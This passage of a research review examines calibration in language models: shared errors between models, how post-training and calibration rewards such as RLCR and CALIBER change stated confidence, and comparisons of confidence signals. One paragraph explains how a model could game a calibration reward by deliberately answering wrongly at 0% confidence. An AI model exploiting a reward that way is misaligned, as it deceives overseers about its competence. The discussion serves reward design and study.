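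Neither figure gives the chance that an answer is right when two models agree on it. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time, both are wrong on 10% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. They agree on the right answer for 70% of questions and on a wrong one for 6%, so agreed answers are right 92% of the time, compared with 80% for one model alone. If their errors were independent and evenly spread over three wrong options, agreed answers would be right 98% of the time.

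On hard questions, a second model can help far less. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. GPT-4.1 also shared a wrong option with Sonnet 4.6 on ten of the 14 questions both got wrong, and with Opus 4.7 on six of 12. These rates of 50% to 71% are higher than the 27% to 38% expected from how often each model chose each letter, although for Opus the difference could be chance. The Claude models gave the same answer as GPT-4.1 on 48% to 63% of all the questions, so at least a third of the answers that GPT-4.1 shared with Haiku were wrong, and at least a fifth of those it shared with Opus.

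Comparing more models doesn't necessarily prevent agreement on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. Across these questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong option was spread fairly evenly from 23% to 100%. Random choices would give about 23%. When all 37 models choose the same option and it is marked wrong, the answer key may be wrong and is worth checking.

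*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. It attributes the gap to shared errors, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors are probably part of the reason, but the vote also included 14 weaker models, and the best model could be identified only with the answer key. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, about the same as the 98.7% expected if 15 models each chose at random among four options. The paper nonetheless takes the 98.4% to mean that the group collectively "knows" the answer.

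Wind and colleagues tested four groups of three models. On average, a group's vote did no better than its best model. Without reference material, all three models in a group chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions. In the group of Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1, the vote was wrong on 14.5% of questions, and in nearly half of those cases (7% of all questions) all three models chose the same wrong option.

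A second model seems to work better as a check on the first than as an extra vote. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. When a model's own samples agreed, other models disagreed with it more if it was wrong. Adding this disagreement to the usual measure of sample agreement improved the ranking of answers and decisions about when to abstain.

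Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's activations. Combining this probe with the original one raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 when the probes were trained on one question set and tested on the other.

Some of the benefit comes from using a better model. For Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 by itself, and adding Qwen's own probe raised this only to 0.879. But a different model can add information even when its probe is weaker. A probe on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.813, below the 0.825 of Qwen's own probe, and the two together scored 0.845.

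### A test on current models

To measure how often current models share their repeated errors, researchers would need open-ended questions written after the models' training data ended, and reasoning models from several developers. They would sample each model many times with the same prompt, record its version and settings, and reword some of the questions to see which errors depend on the prompt. When model A gives the same answer in every sample, they would report how often that answer is right if model B gives it too, and how often it is right if B gives a different one.

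Such a test would have to be large. If A repeats a wrong answer on 1% of questions, 10,000 questions yield about 100 such errors, enough to estimate the proportion that B also makes to within about ten percentage points. Experts would also have to check each of these errors, because if 1% of the answer key is wrong, it could produce as many false errors as real ones.

Suppose A also repeats the right answer on 9,000 of the questions, and B disagrees with A on 5% of those. If B shares 10 of A's 100 repeated errors, a person who reviews every disagreement will read 540 answers and find 90 errors. If B shares 60 of them, the same person will read 490 answers, find 40 errors and miss the other 60.

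## What training and longer reasoning do to calibration

Repeated errors would do less harm if models gave them low confidence. Models often don't, and there is evidence for two possible explanations. Some researchers blame post-training, in which case developers could fix the problem by changing what it rewards. The other explanation is that any person or model that judges its own answers imperfectly will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

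### Before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training worsens calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On a subset of MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the ECE of the model's token probabilities rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it, which is still fairly low. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions were right 93% of the time when the model gave them an average probability of 96%. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5's answers were right only 55% of the time.

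Reinforcement learning, a common method of post-training, can cause this kind of change. The model writes answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose that on some kind of two-option question, option A is right 70% of the time. To minimize log loss, the model should give A a probability of 70%. If it then samples its answers, it will be right 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). But if a right answer earns one point, a model that chooses A with probability $\pi$ earns on average

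$$0.7\pi + 0.3(1-\pi) = 0.3 + 0.4\pi$$

This is highest at $\pi = 1$. Always choosing A raises accuracy to 70%, but the token probability and the sample agreement are now both 100%. They were calibrated before, and now they overstate the chance of being right by 30 points. (Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, so real training stops short of this extreme.)

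Nakkiran and colleagues, whose theory ties calibration to log loss, compared three versions of the open model Mistral 7B: the base model, the same model after training to imitate example replies, and that second version after further training on pairs of better and worse replies. Imitation training uses log loss, but the method they tested for training on pairs does not. The version trained on pairs was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

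The Mistral result covers only one family of models. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared image-and-text models from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families before and after fine-tuning, and found that calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. This may not conflict with the Mistral result, because LLaVA's fine-tuning consists of imitating example replies.

### Rewards for certainty and for guessing

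The calculation above explains overconfident token probabilities better than overconfident statements, because a grader that checks only the answer gives the same score whatever percentage the model states. But Michael and colleagues point out that if users prefer assured answers, training on their preferences may teach a model to state higher confidence.

Training on human ratings is most likely to reward unwarranted certainty when raters can't check the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater adds half a point when an answer sounds certain, but takes off two points if she notices that it is wrong. If she notices every error, sounding certain raises the expected score only when the answer's chance $p$ of being right satisfies $0.5 > 2(1-p)$, which means $p$ is above 75%. If she notices only one error in five, the expected penalty is at most 0.4 points, so sounding certain raises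 the expected score even when the answer is sure to be wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, find a related incentive in the tests that developers use. They argue that a pretrained model will make some false statements because it can't distinguish them from facts, and that tests then reward it for guessing instead of admitting that it doesn't know. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent tests that mark answers simply right or wrong, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. (Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, but this doesn't affect the accuracy score.)

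Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions, and a right answer earns one point while a blank earns nothing. Models E and F can both answer 60 correctly without guessing. Model E guesses on the other 40 and gets ten right, while Model F leaves them blank.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Model E (guesses) | Model F (abstains) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

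With no penalty, Model E appears ten points better although it contains no information that Model F lacks. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the tests that dominate the leaderboards. They think adding separate hallucination tests would not be enough, since developers would still have a reason to train models to guess on the main ones.

A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain when it is unlikely to be right, but it doesn't reward accurate confidence in the answers it gives. A model that states 99% confidence in every answer gets the same reward as one that gives the same answers but distinguishes 60% from 95%. Guessing isn't always overconfident either, because a model can guess and state 25%. To make a model state accurate percentages, the reward has to depend on them.

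### Rewarding accurate percentages

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced such a reward in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

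$$p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.45 for stating 50% and 0.40 for stating 100%. When $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

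The reward needs the correctness term. Without it, an accurately rated answer would earn $-p(1-p)$, and a model could get the maximum of zero by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that replacing the Brier term with log loss, which has no upper limit, would allow this exploit again. Under log loss, a model that correctly states 50% earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, less than the zero it would get for a deliberate error. Even doubling the Brier term would allow the exploit, because the expected reward for an accurately rated answer becomes $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 50%.

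Damani and colleagues report that RLCR improved calibration while ordinary reinforcement learning harmed it, and that accuracy remained strong. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters. They also tested their own method, which asks the model for its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and training compares this estimate with the share of its sampled attempts that are right. After answering, it estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and training compares this estimate with whether the answer was marked right. If four of eight attempts succeed, the best first estimate is 50% for all eight, while the second should be high for the four right answers and low for the others.

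The table shows the stated confidence after reasoning. All the reinforcement learning used maths problems, so the GPQA science questions test whether the training carries over to another subject.

| ECE / AUROC | 7B, maths | 7B, GPQA | 30B, maths | 30B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.208 / 0.644 | 0.419 / 0.584 | 0.137 / 0.609 | 0.248 / 0.626 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.211 / 0.502 | 0.609 / 0.503 | 0.162 / 0.528 | 0.400 / 0.503 |
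| RLCR | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.130 / 0.618 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 / 0.806 | 0.093 / 0.585 | 0.022 / 0.797 | 0.025 / 0.731 |

After training on correctness alone, the smaller model was right on 38.6% of the GPQA questions with an ECE of 0.609, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. The reward did not depend on stated confidence, but training probably reinforces the whole of a successful response, including the confidence stated at the end. If right answers come with slightly higher confidence than wrong ones, rewarding right answers makes high confidence more common across all answers.

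CALIBER reduced this model's ECE on GPQA to 0.093, but its AUROC was 0.585, almost the same as before training. The model had learned to state lower confidence without getting better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have got by stating its average accuracy every time. The larger model did get better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and its Brier score of 0.205 was well below the 0.244 it would have got by stating its average accuracy every time.

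RLCR made the larger model less accurate on GPQA, which the table doesn't show. The model was right 54.0% of the time before training, 59.9% after training on correctness alone and 42.8% after RLCR. CALIBER kept most of the gain from training on correctness, with 58.0%. The maths results may slightly overstate how well every method performs, because Finlay and colleagues used the same maths questions to choose which saved version of each model to report.

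Swapping which target went with which estimate raised the ECE of both models on all three question sets outside maths, for example from 0.025 to 0.143 for the larger model on GPQA. On maths, the swap slightly lowered the smaller model's ECE, from 0.028 to 0.024.

### Confidence figures the model never tries

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that training on correctness alone had a more mixed effect. With Qwen3-8B, it lowered the average ECE from 0.344 to 0.315 on eight sets of maths problems, but raised it from 0.469 to 0.515 on eight sets of other questions. RLCR lowered the average to 0.145 on the maths problems and 0.312 on the other questions.

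Wang and colleagues think RLCR could do better if models began with more varied confidence. Of the responses they sampled from three open models before training, fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward figures that the model writes. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 responses out of 100 and 30% in the other. In their formula, the push towards 30% is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is how often the model states 30%, so the push is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated each figure half the time.

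Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B was trained to imitate examples with an equal number of responses at each confidence level. Both right and wrong answers were used as examples of confidence, but only right ones as examples of reasoning. RLCR then reached an ECE of 0.086 on maths and 0.182 on the other questions, with a higher AUROC on both and no loss of accuracy.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were right. His plan, preregistered before he collected the evaluation data, kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, so the training data lacked low-confidence examples. After training, AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

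The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the training did little to teach the model to state anything but 95%. Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter, which he presents as exploratory. The AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model now stated either 5% or 95% for almost every answer. Its answers at 95% were right 77% of the time and those at 5% were right 22% of the time. Accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training.

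Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, had more success with a larger model, GPT-4.1-mini. They measured how often its sampled answers agreed, worked out how accurate answers with that level of agreement usually were, and trained the model to state that accuracy. On new MMLU-Pro questions, its ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.05 and its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68, with little change in accuracy.

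The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to question sets the model wasn't trained on. When Steyvers and colleagues trained the model on three question sets and tested it on others, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal ones. On TruthfulQA it rose from 0.10 to 0.18, although this change wasn't statistically significant. Training the model to pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right didn't improve the AUROC of its percentages, which measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The model seems to have learned a particular way of reporting confidence more than a general ability to judge its answers.

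### Hard and easy questions

Across all questions, the eleven models Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by an average of 9 points, but the size and even the direction of the error depended on the questions. The table averages their results for each model. SciQ has science questions, SAT-EN tests reading comprehension, BoolQ has true-or-false questions and LSAT-AR has logic puzzles. In HaluEval, the models rated answers supplied by the researchers, about half of them false. In LifeEval, they predicted how long people would live.

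| | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE, reasoning models | ECE, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 96% | 91% | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| SAT-EN | 94% | 82% | 0.140 | 0.155 |
| BoolQ | 82% | 92% | 0.100 | 0.123 |
| LSAT-AR | 59% | 84% | 0.186 | 0.395 |
| LifeEval | 53% | 61% | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| HaluEval | 52% | 69% | 0.154 | 0.202 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest question sets and overconfident on the other four, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect in people. Whether a question is hard depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 86% and its accuracy was 36%, while o3's stated confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 97%. The models' average overconfidence also depends on the mix of questions, and falls from 9 points to 7 if all six sets count equally.

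Michael and colleagues' simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable. Suppose a model is right on 90% of an easy batch of questions and 50% of an equally large hard batch, but can't tell which batch a question comes from. It should state 70% confidence every time, which makes it perfectly calibrated overall but 20 points underconfident on the easy batch and 20 points overconfident on the hard one.

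LifeEval tests whether models adjust their confidence when a question's difficulty is obvious. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model predicts their age at death and states how likely the prediction is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual chance comes from US government life tables. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence, but the actual chance averaged 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, but the chance was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by only 0.56 points for each point of actual chance, even though the question stated the margin.

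Training with RLCR doesn't necessarily remove this effect. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, its accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its stated confidence was only 10 points lower.

### Whether longer reasoning makes models overconfident

On LifeEval, reasoning models had a much lower ECE than chat models (0.037 against 0.150), although their average scores were almost the same (54.2% and 52.8%). Higher accuracy therefore can't explain the difference, as it might on the logic puzzles, where the reasoning models were right 75% of the time and the chat models 45%. On the science questions, the two groups had nearly the same ECE.

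Reasoning models may have done well on LifeEval partly because they had memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the responses, and it found that o3 used specific values from the tables on 50% of the questions, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 71%. The two Claude reasoning models almost never did, yet their ECEs (0.040 and 0.063) were lower than the best chat model's (GPT-4o, 0.085), so memorization doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. But LifeEval tests how well a model estimates the odds of an event, which is a different skill from judging whether its own reasoning contains a mistake.

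Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that longer reasoning can make a model overconfident, but their experiment doesn't show this. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions with four levels of reasoning. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 49 points when the model answered directly, but by only 24.5 points when it reasoned the most. They could also use only 42% of the responses they collected in the study. They suggest that a model's first few words commit it to an answer, and that the rest of the reasoning adds support for that answer whether or not it is right. This is plausible, and it would explain why a long explanation can be convincing but wrong.

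Their argument relies instead on the ECE, which was highest after a little reasoning. But the reported values can't be correct. The ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy within groups of answers, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap. With the most reasoning, they report an ECE of 0.015 but an overall gap of 0.245.

The evidence of harm is stronger for training models to reason than for letting them reason for longer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), which found that training for reasoning can make models worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. This fits Finlay and colleagues' results, since reasoning models are often rewarded only for correct answers. Reasoning can help a model revise its confidence, though it helped only slightly in their experiment. Outside maths, the smaller CALIBER model raised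 its confidence by 5.0 points after reasoning when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when its answer was wrong.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared three reasoning settings of one model, GPT-5, which avoids the differences between model families. The Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high setting. The ECEs were 0.078, 0.067 and 0.076, and differed by less than they varied between repeated runs. More reasoning had at most a small benefit, and there was no sign that it made GPT-5 much more overconfident.

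### Recent commercial models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues' questions also give a comparison of commercial models up to early 2026. The 200 questions cover spatial puzzles, exact calculations, the wording of well-known books and facts that the models couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. One person answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each.

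The last column gives the Brier score that each would have got by always stating their average accuracy.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
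| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached the same Brier score, Gemini more through its higher accuracy and Claude more through its confidence figures. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question, so overconfidence is no longer universal. Newer models are not always better calibrated, though. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models.

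These questions probably make it easier than usual to state sensible confidence. A quarter of them are obviously unanswerable, and the prompt explains that 25 means a random guess. A model that recognizes such questions and follows the instruction gets a reasonable score on them without judging any difficult reasoning. Mistakes in a plausible legal argument or medical diagnosis would be much harder to notice.

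Developers have released newer models since this test, but most don't publish calibration results, so outsiders have little evidence of how well calibrated these models are.

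## Which confidence signal best separates right answers from wrong ones

A signal with an AUROC of 0.8 in one study isn't necessarily better than a signal with an AUROC of 0.7 in another, because the second study may have used questions on which right and wrong answers are harder to tell apart. A fair comparison applies every signal to the same model's answers to the same questions, though the best signal can still depend on the metric.

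### Same answers, different winners

Ding compared three signals, and a score that averages their rankings, on 50 GPQA science questions answered by GPT-4.1 mini. Stated confidence was the mean of ten ratings from 0 to 100. Higher is better for correlation, and lower is better in the last two columns.

| | Questions with a score | Rank correlation with correctness | Area under risk-coverage curve | ECE |
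|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement | 50 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 50 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Average of ranks | 50 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

A different signal does best on each of the three metrics, and none of the leads is secure. Agreement has the highest correlation, but its 95% interval (0.05 to 0.57) largely overlaps with that of stated confidence (−0.10 to 0.49). Stated confidence has the lowest area under the risk-coverage curve, but Ding could extract a figure for only 39 of the questions, and these were a favourable subset. The combined score has the lowest ECE, but this may be partly a coincidence, because averaging ranks probably gives scores centred on 0.5 and GPT-4.1 mini gets about half of the GPQA questions right.

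Kim and Kang's much larger comparison found a similar conflict between metrics. When they measured token probabilities after a bare question, stated confidence had the better AUROC but the worse ECE (0.433 against 0.309). When they instead measured token probabilities using the prompt that had produced the answers, token probabilities did better on both metrics.

Kim and Kang traced most of this change to one instruction. When the model was told to give only a short guess, without being asked for any confidence, the token score's average AUROC went from 0.15 below that of stated confidence to 0.02 above it. After a bare question, a chat model would probably answer in a full sentence, so it gives the single word "Canberra" a low probability because of its form. Scoring short answers after a bare question therefore puts token-level confidence at a disadvantage.

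A strict threshold can also change which signal works best. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tests models as detectors of unsafe or hallucinated text, at thresholds that allow false alarms on only 1% of negative cases. With stated confidence, the models caught 15.5% of the positive cases when they reasoned first and 10% when they didn't. Token probabilities did better. Stated confidence clusters on a few high values, which leaves few places to put a strict threshold.

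### Short factual answers

*The First Token Knows* (2026) compares confidence signals in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 factual questions from each of PopQA and TriviaQA. Its token score uses only the model's confidence at the first token of the answer. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested four signals as baselines for their own method. They used four small open models on TriviaQA, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA. The table gives average AUROCs.

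| | Token probability | Sample agreement | P(True) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The First Token Knows*, both sets | 0.82 | 0.79 | not listed | 0.70 |
| Wang and Stengel-Eskin, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Wang and Stengel-Eskin, SimpleQA | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Token probabilities did slightly better than agreement on average, although agreement was clearly ahead for Llama 3.2 3B (0.81 against 0.76). The two should be close, because agreement across repeated samples estimates the model's probability for its answer. Reading that probability directly avoids sampling error, as long as the answer has one usual wording.

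The performance of P(True) varies much more from study to study. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 across three models answering questions about tables. For a Gemini model, P(True) scored 0.507 and stated confidence scored 0.812. Both signals come from asking a model to judge its own answer, so a small difference in how the question is asked can apparently have a large effect on AUROC.

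*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a True/False check on ARC's multiple-choice science questions. For the small model Phi-2, the check had a Brier score of 0.204, against 0.269 for the answer's average token probability (lower is better). For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the scores were 0.370 and 0.427. But always stating 50% confidence gives a score of 0.25, so neither of the DeepSeek model's signals was usable without correction.

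### When the model reasons first

In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) tested language models on nine datasets of word problems, multi-step questions, planning and family relationships. They sampled 40 answers per question and computed sample agreement, entropy-based consistency and the lead. Entropy-based consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the answers' entropy to the maximum possible for that number of distinct answers. The lead is the majority answer's share minus the runner-up's.

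The three measures can rank questions differently by certainty. In one of the paper's examples, the top answer has 50% of the samples, the second has 49%, and eight others share the remaining 1%. In the other, the top answer also has 50%, but nine others share the rest equally. Agreement is 0.50 in both. The lead is 0.01 in the first example and 0.44 in the second, while entropy-based consistency falls from 0.67 to 0.22. The lead compares only the top two answers, whereas entropy-based consistency is higher when fewer answers hold most of the samples.

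| Brier score (lower is better) | Agreement | Entropy-based | Lead | Best stated confidence | Token probability | Best P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.249 | 0.209 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | not tested | 0.252 | not tested |

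All three consistency measures beat every alternative that Lyu and colleagues tested, and the choice among the three mattered less. But the Brier score combines calibration with ranking, and they didn't rescale the token probabilities. LLaMA 7B's token probabilities had a Brier score of 0.474, so they must have been far too high or too low overall, though they might still have ranked the answers fairly well. Lyu and colleagues also averaged the probabilities over everything the model wrote, which included an explanation for four of their five prompts.

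*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) separates the effect of reasoning more cleanly by testing the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about images, with and without written reasoning. Its main metric, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how much errors fall as a system discards its least confident answers first. Random ordering scores 0 and perfect ordering scores 1. Each table cell gives the ratio without reasoning, then with it.

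| | Probability of the answer | P(True), with "yes" or "no" | Agreement of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710, 0.231 | 0.709, 0.314 | 0.525, 0.264 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 0.525, 0.241 | 0.465, 0.441 | 0.436, 0.478 |
| Expert questions (MMMU-Pro) | 0.450, 0.123 | 0.380, 0.409 | 0.107, 0.434 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 0.432, 0.219 | 0.473, 0.557 | 0.345, 0.684 |

Without reasoning, answer probability was the best of these three signals on every set except mathematics. With reasoning, agreement was the best on every set except pet breeds, where reasoning made all three signals worse. A version of the model trained to reason showed much the same shift. On the mathematics questions, its answer probability had a ratio of 0.011, compared with 0.767 for agreement.

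Welch and colleagues blame an effect that Michael and colleagues noted, in which reasoning that names an answer biases the probability the model gives that answer on the answer line. In one example, the model gives a length as 3 inches instead of 2, and its confidence rises as its reasoning converges on 3.

They tested this explanation on about 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the reasoning mentioned the answer, by masking every mention and recomputing the probability of the same final answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is strong evidence for the explanation on OK-VQA. The test is harder to interpret on mathematics, because masking random tokens made the ranking much worse.

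Agreement avoids this problem. If the model's reasoning leads to 3 inches in six samples and 2 inches in four, each final answer may have a probability near 100%, but the agreement is 60%.

### The probability of a whole response

Another possible signal is the probability of the model's whole output, including its reasoning. Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested this in *When are likely answers right?*, using open Qwen and Olmo models, six benchmarks and eight ways of choosing tokens.

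Zenn and Geiping found that more probable responses were usually right more often when compared across different questions within a benchmark. The correlation was strongest on MATH-500 and mostly positive for post-trained models. For base models, it was negative on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows formatting instructions. They calculated these correlations from averages over ten groups of responses. Averaging removes most of the scatter, so even a near-perfect correlation doesn't mean that probability can be used to identify individual errors.

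Among 32 responses to the *same* question, the correlations between probability and correctness centred on zero for every benchmark except MATH-500, so probability gave little help in choosing between a model's answers. Weighting votes by probability often did worse than counting them equally. Changing a setting such as the temperature made responses more probable without reliably making them more correct.

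A response's probability may therefore mainly reflect how hard the question is, like the score that Xia and colleagues simulated.

Length may explain some of this. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so their total probability would be lower even if the average probability per token were the same.

Averaging over tokens doesn't necessarily remove the effect of length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, examined DeepConf, a method that discards or stops unpromising chains of reasoning. DeepConf averages token-level confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each chain by its lowest average. Mallappa sampled 16 chains per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared right and wrong chains for the same problem.

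| AUROC within a problem | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length (shorter ranks higher) | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's score after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

After the correction for length, DeepConf's score did no better than chance, partly because it uses the lowest window average in a chain. A longer chain has more windows, so its lowest average tends to be lower even if nothing has gone wrong. Mallappa confirmed this within single MATH-500 chains, where the score fell by 0.74 as the part examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the token scores, which removes slow drifts in confidence, the score fell by only 0.15.

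The test covers one small model, and only 31 of the 200 MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong chains. Mallappa notes that DeepConf's developers report gains with much larger models on harder problems. Anyone who claims such a gain should still show that it exceeds the gain from preferring shorter chains, which requires no probabilities.

### Comparing an answer with its alternatives

Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose a method called DINCO to address a different weakness of stated confidence. A model that knows nothing about a person called Kang Ji-hwan may state 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% that he was born in 1990. These can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suspect that when a model knows little about a subject, just seeing a claim makes the model more inclined to accept it.

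DINCO has the model generate alternatives to its answer and judge each one in a separate request. If $v_0$ is the confidence in the answer and $v_i$ the confidence in alternative $i$, the normalised confidence is

$$n = \frac{v_0}{\max\left(1,\; v_0 + \sum_i w_i v_i\right)}$$

A second model, which detects entailment and contradiction, sets the weights $w_i$. An alternative gets little weight if it doesn't contradict the answer, and duplicates share their weight. The final score is the average of $n$ and sample agreement.

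Suppose the model answers "1980" with 60% confidence. It also gives 60% to "1990", 40% to "1985" and 70% to "the 1980s". Because "the 1980s" is compatible with 1980, its weight is 0, while the other two alternatives have a weight of 1. The total is $0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.6$, so $n = 0.6/1.6 = 0.375$. If two of five sampled answers say 1980, agreement is 0.4 and DINCO gives about 39%. When the total is below 1, the maximum in the formula prevents division from raising the confidence. With 30% for the answer and 10% for its only rival, plain division would give 75%, but DINCO leaves $n$ at 30%.

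Averaging two signals helps most when they make different mistakes. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate matched its own highest-rated answer only 592 times.

| | TriviaQA: ECE / AUROC | SimpleQA: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.187 / 0.787 | 0.181 / 0.787 |
| Sample agreement | 0.209 / 0.772 | 0.195 / 0.749 |
| DINCO | 0.110 / 0.849 | 0.089 / 0.774 |
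| DINCO from text alone | not listed | 0.120 / 0.651 |

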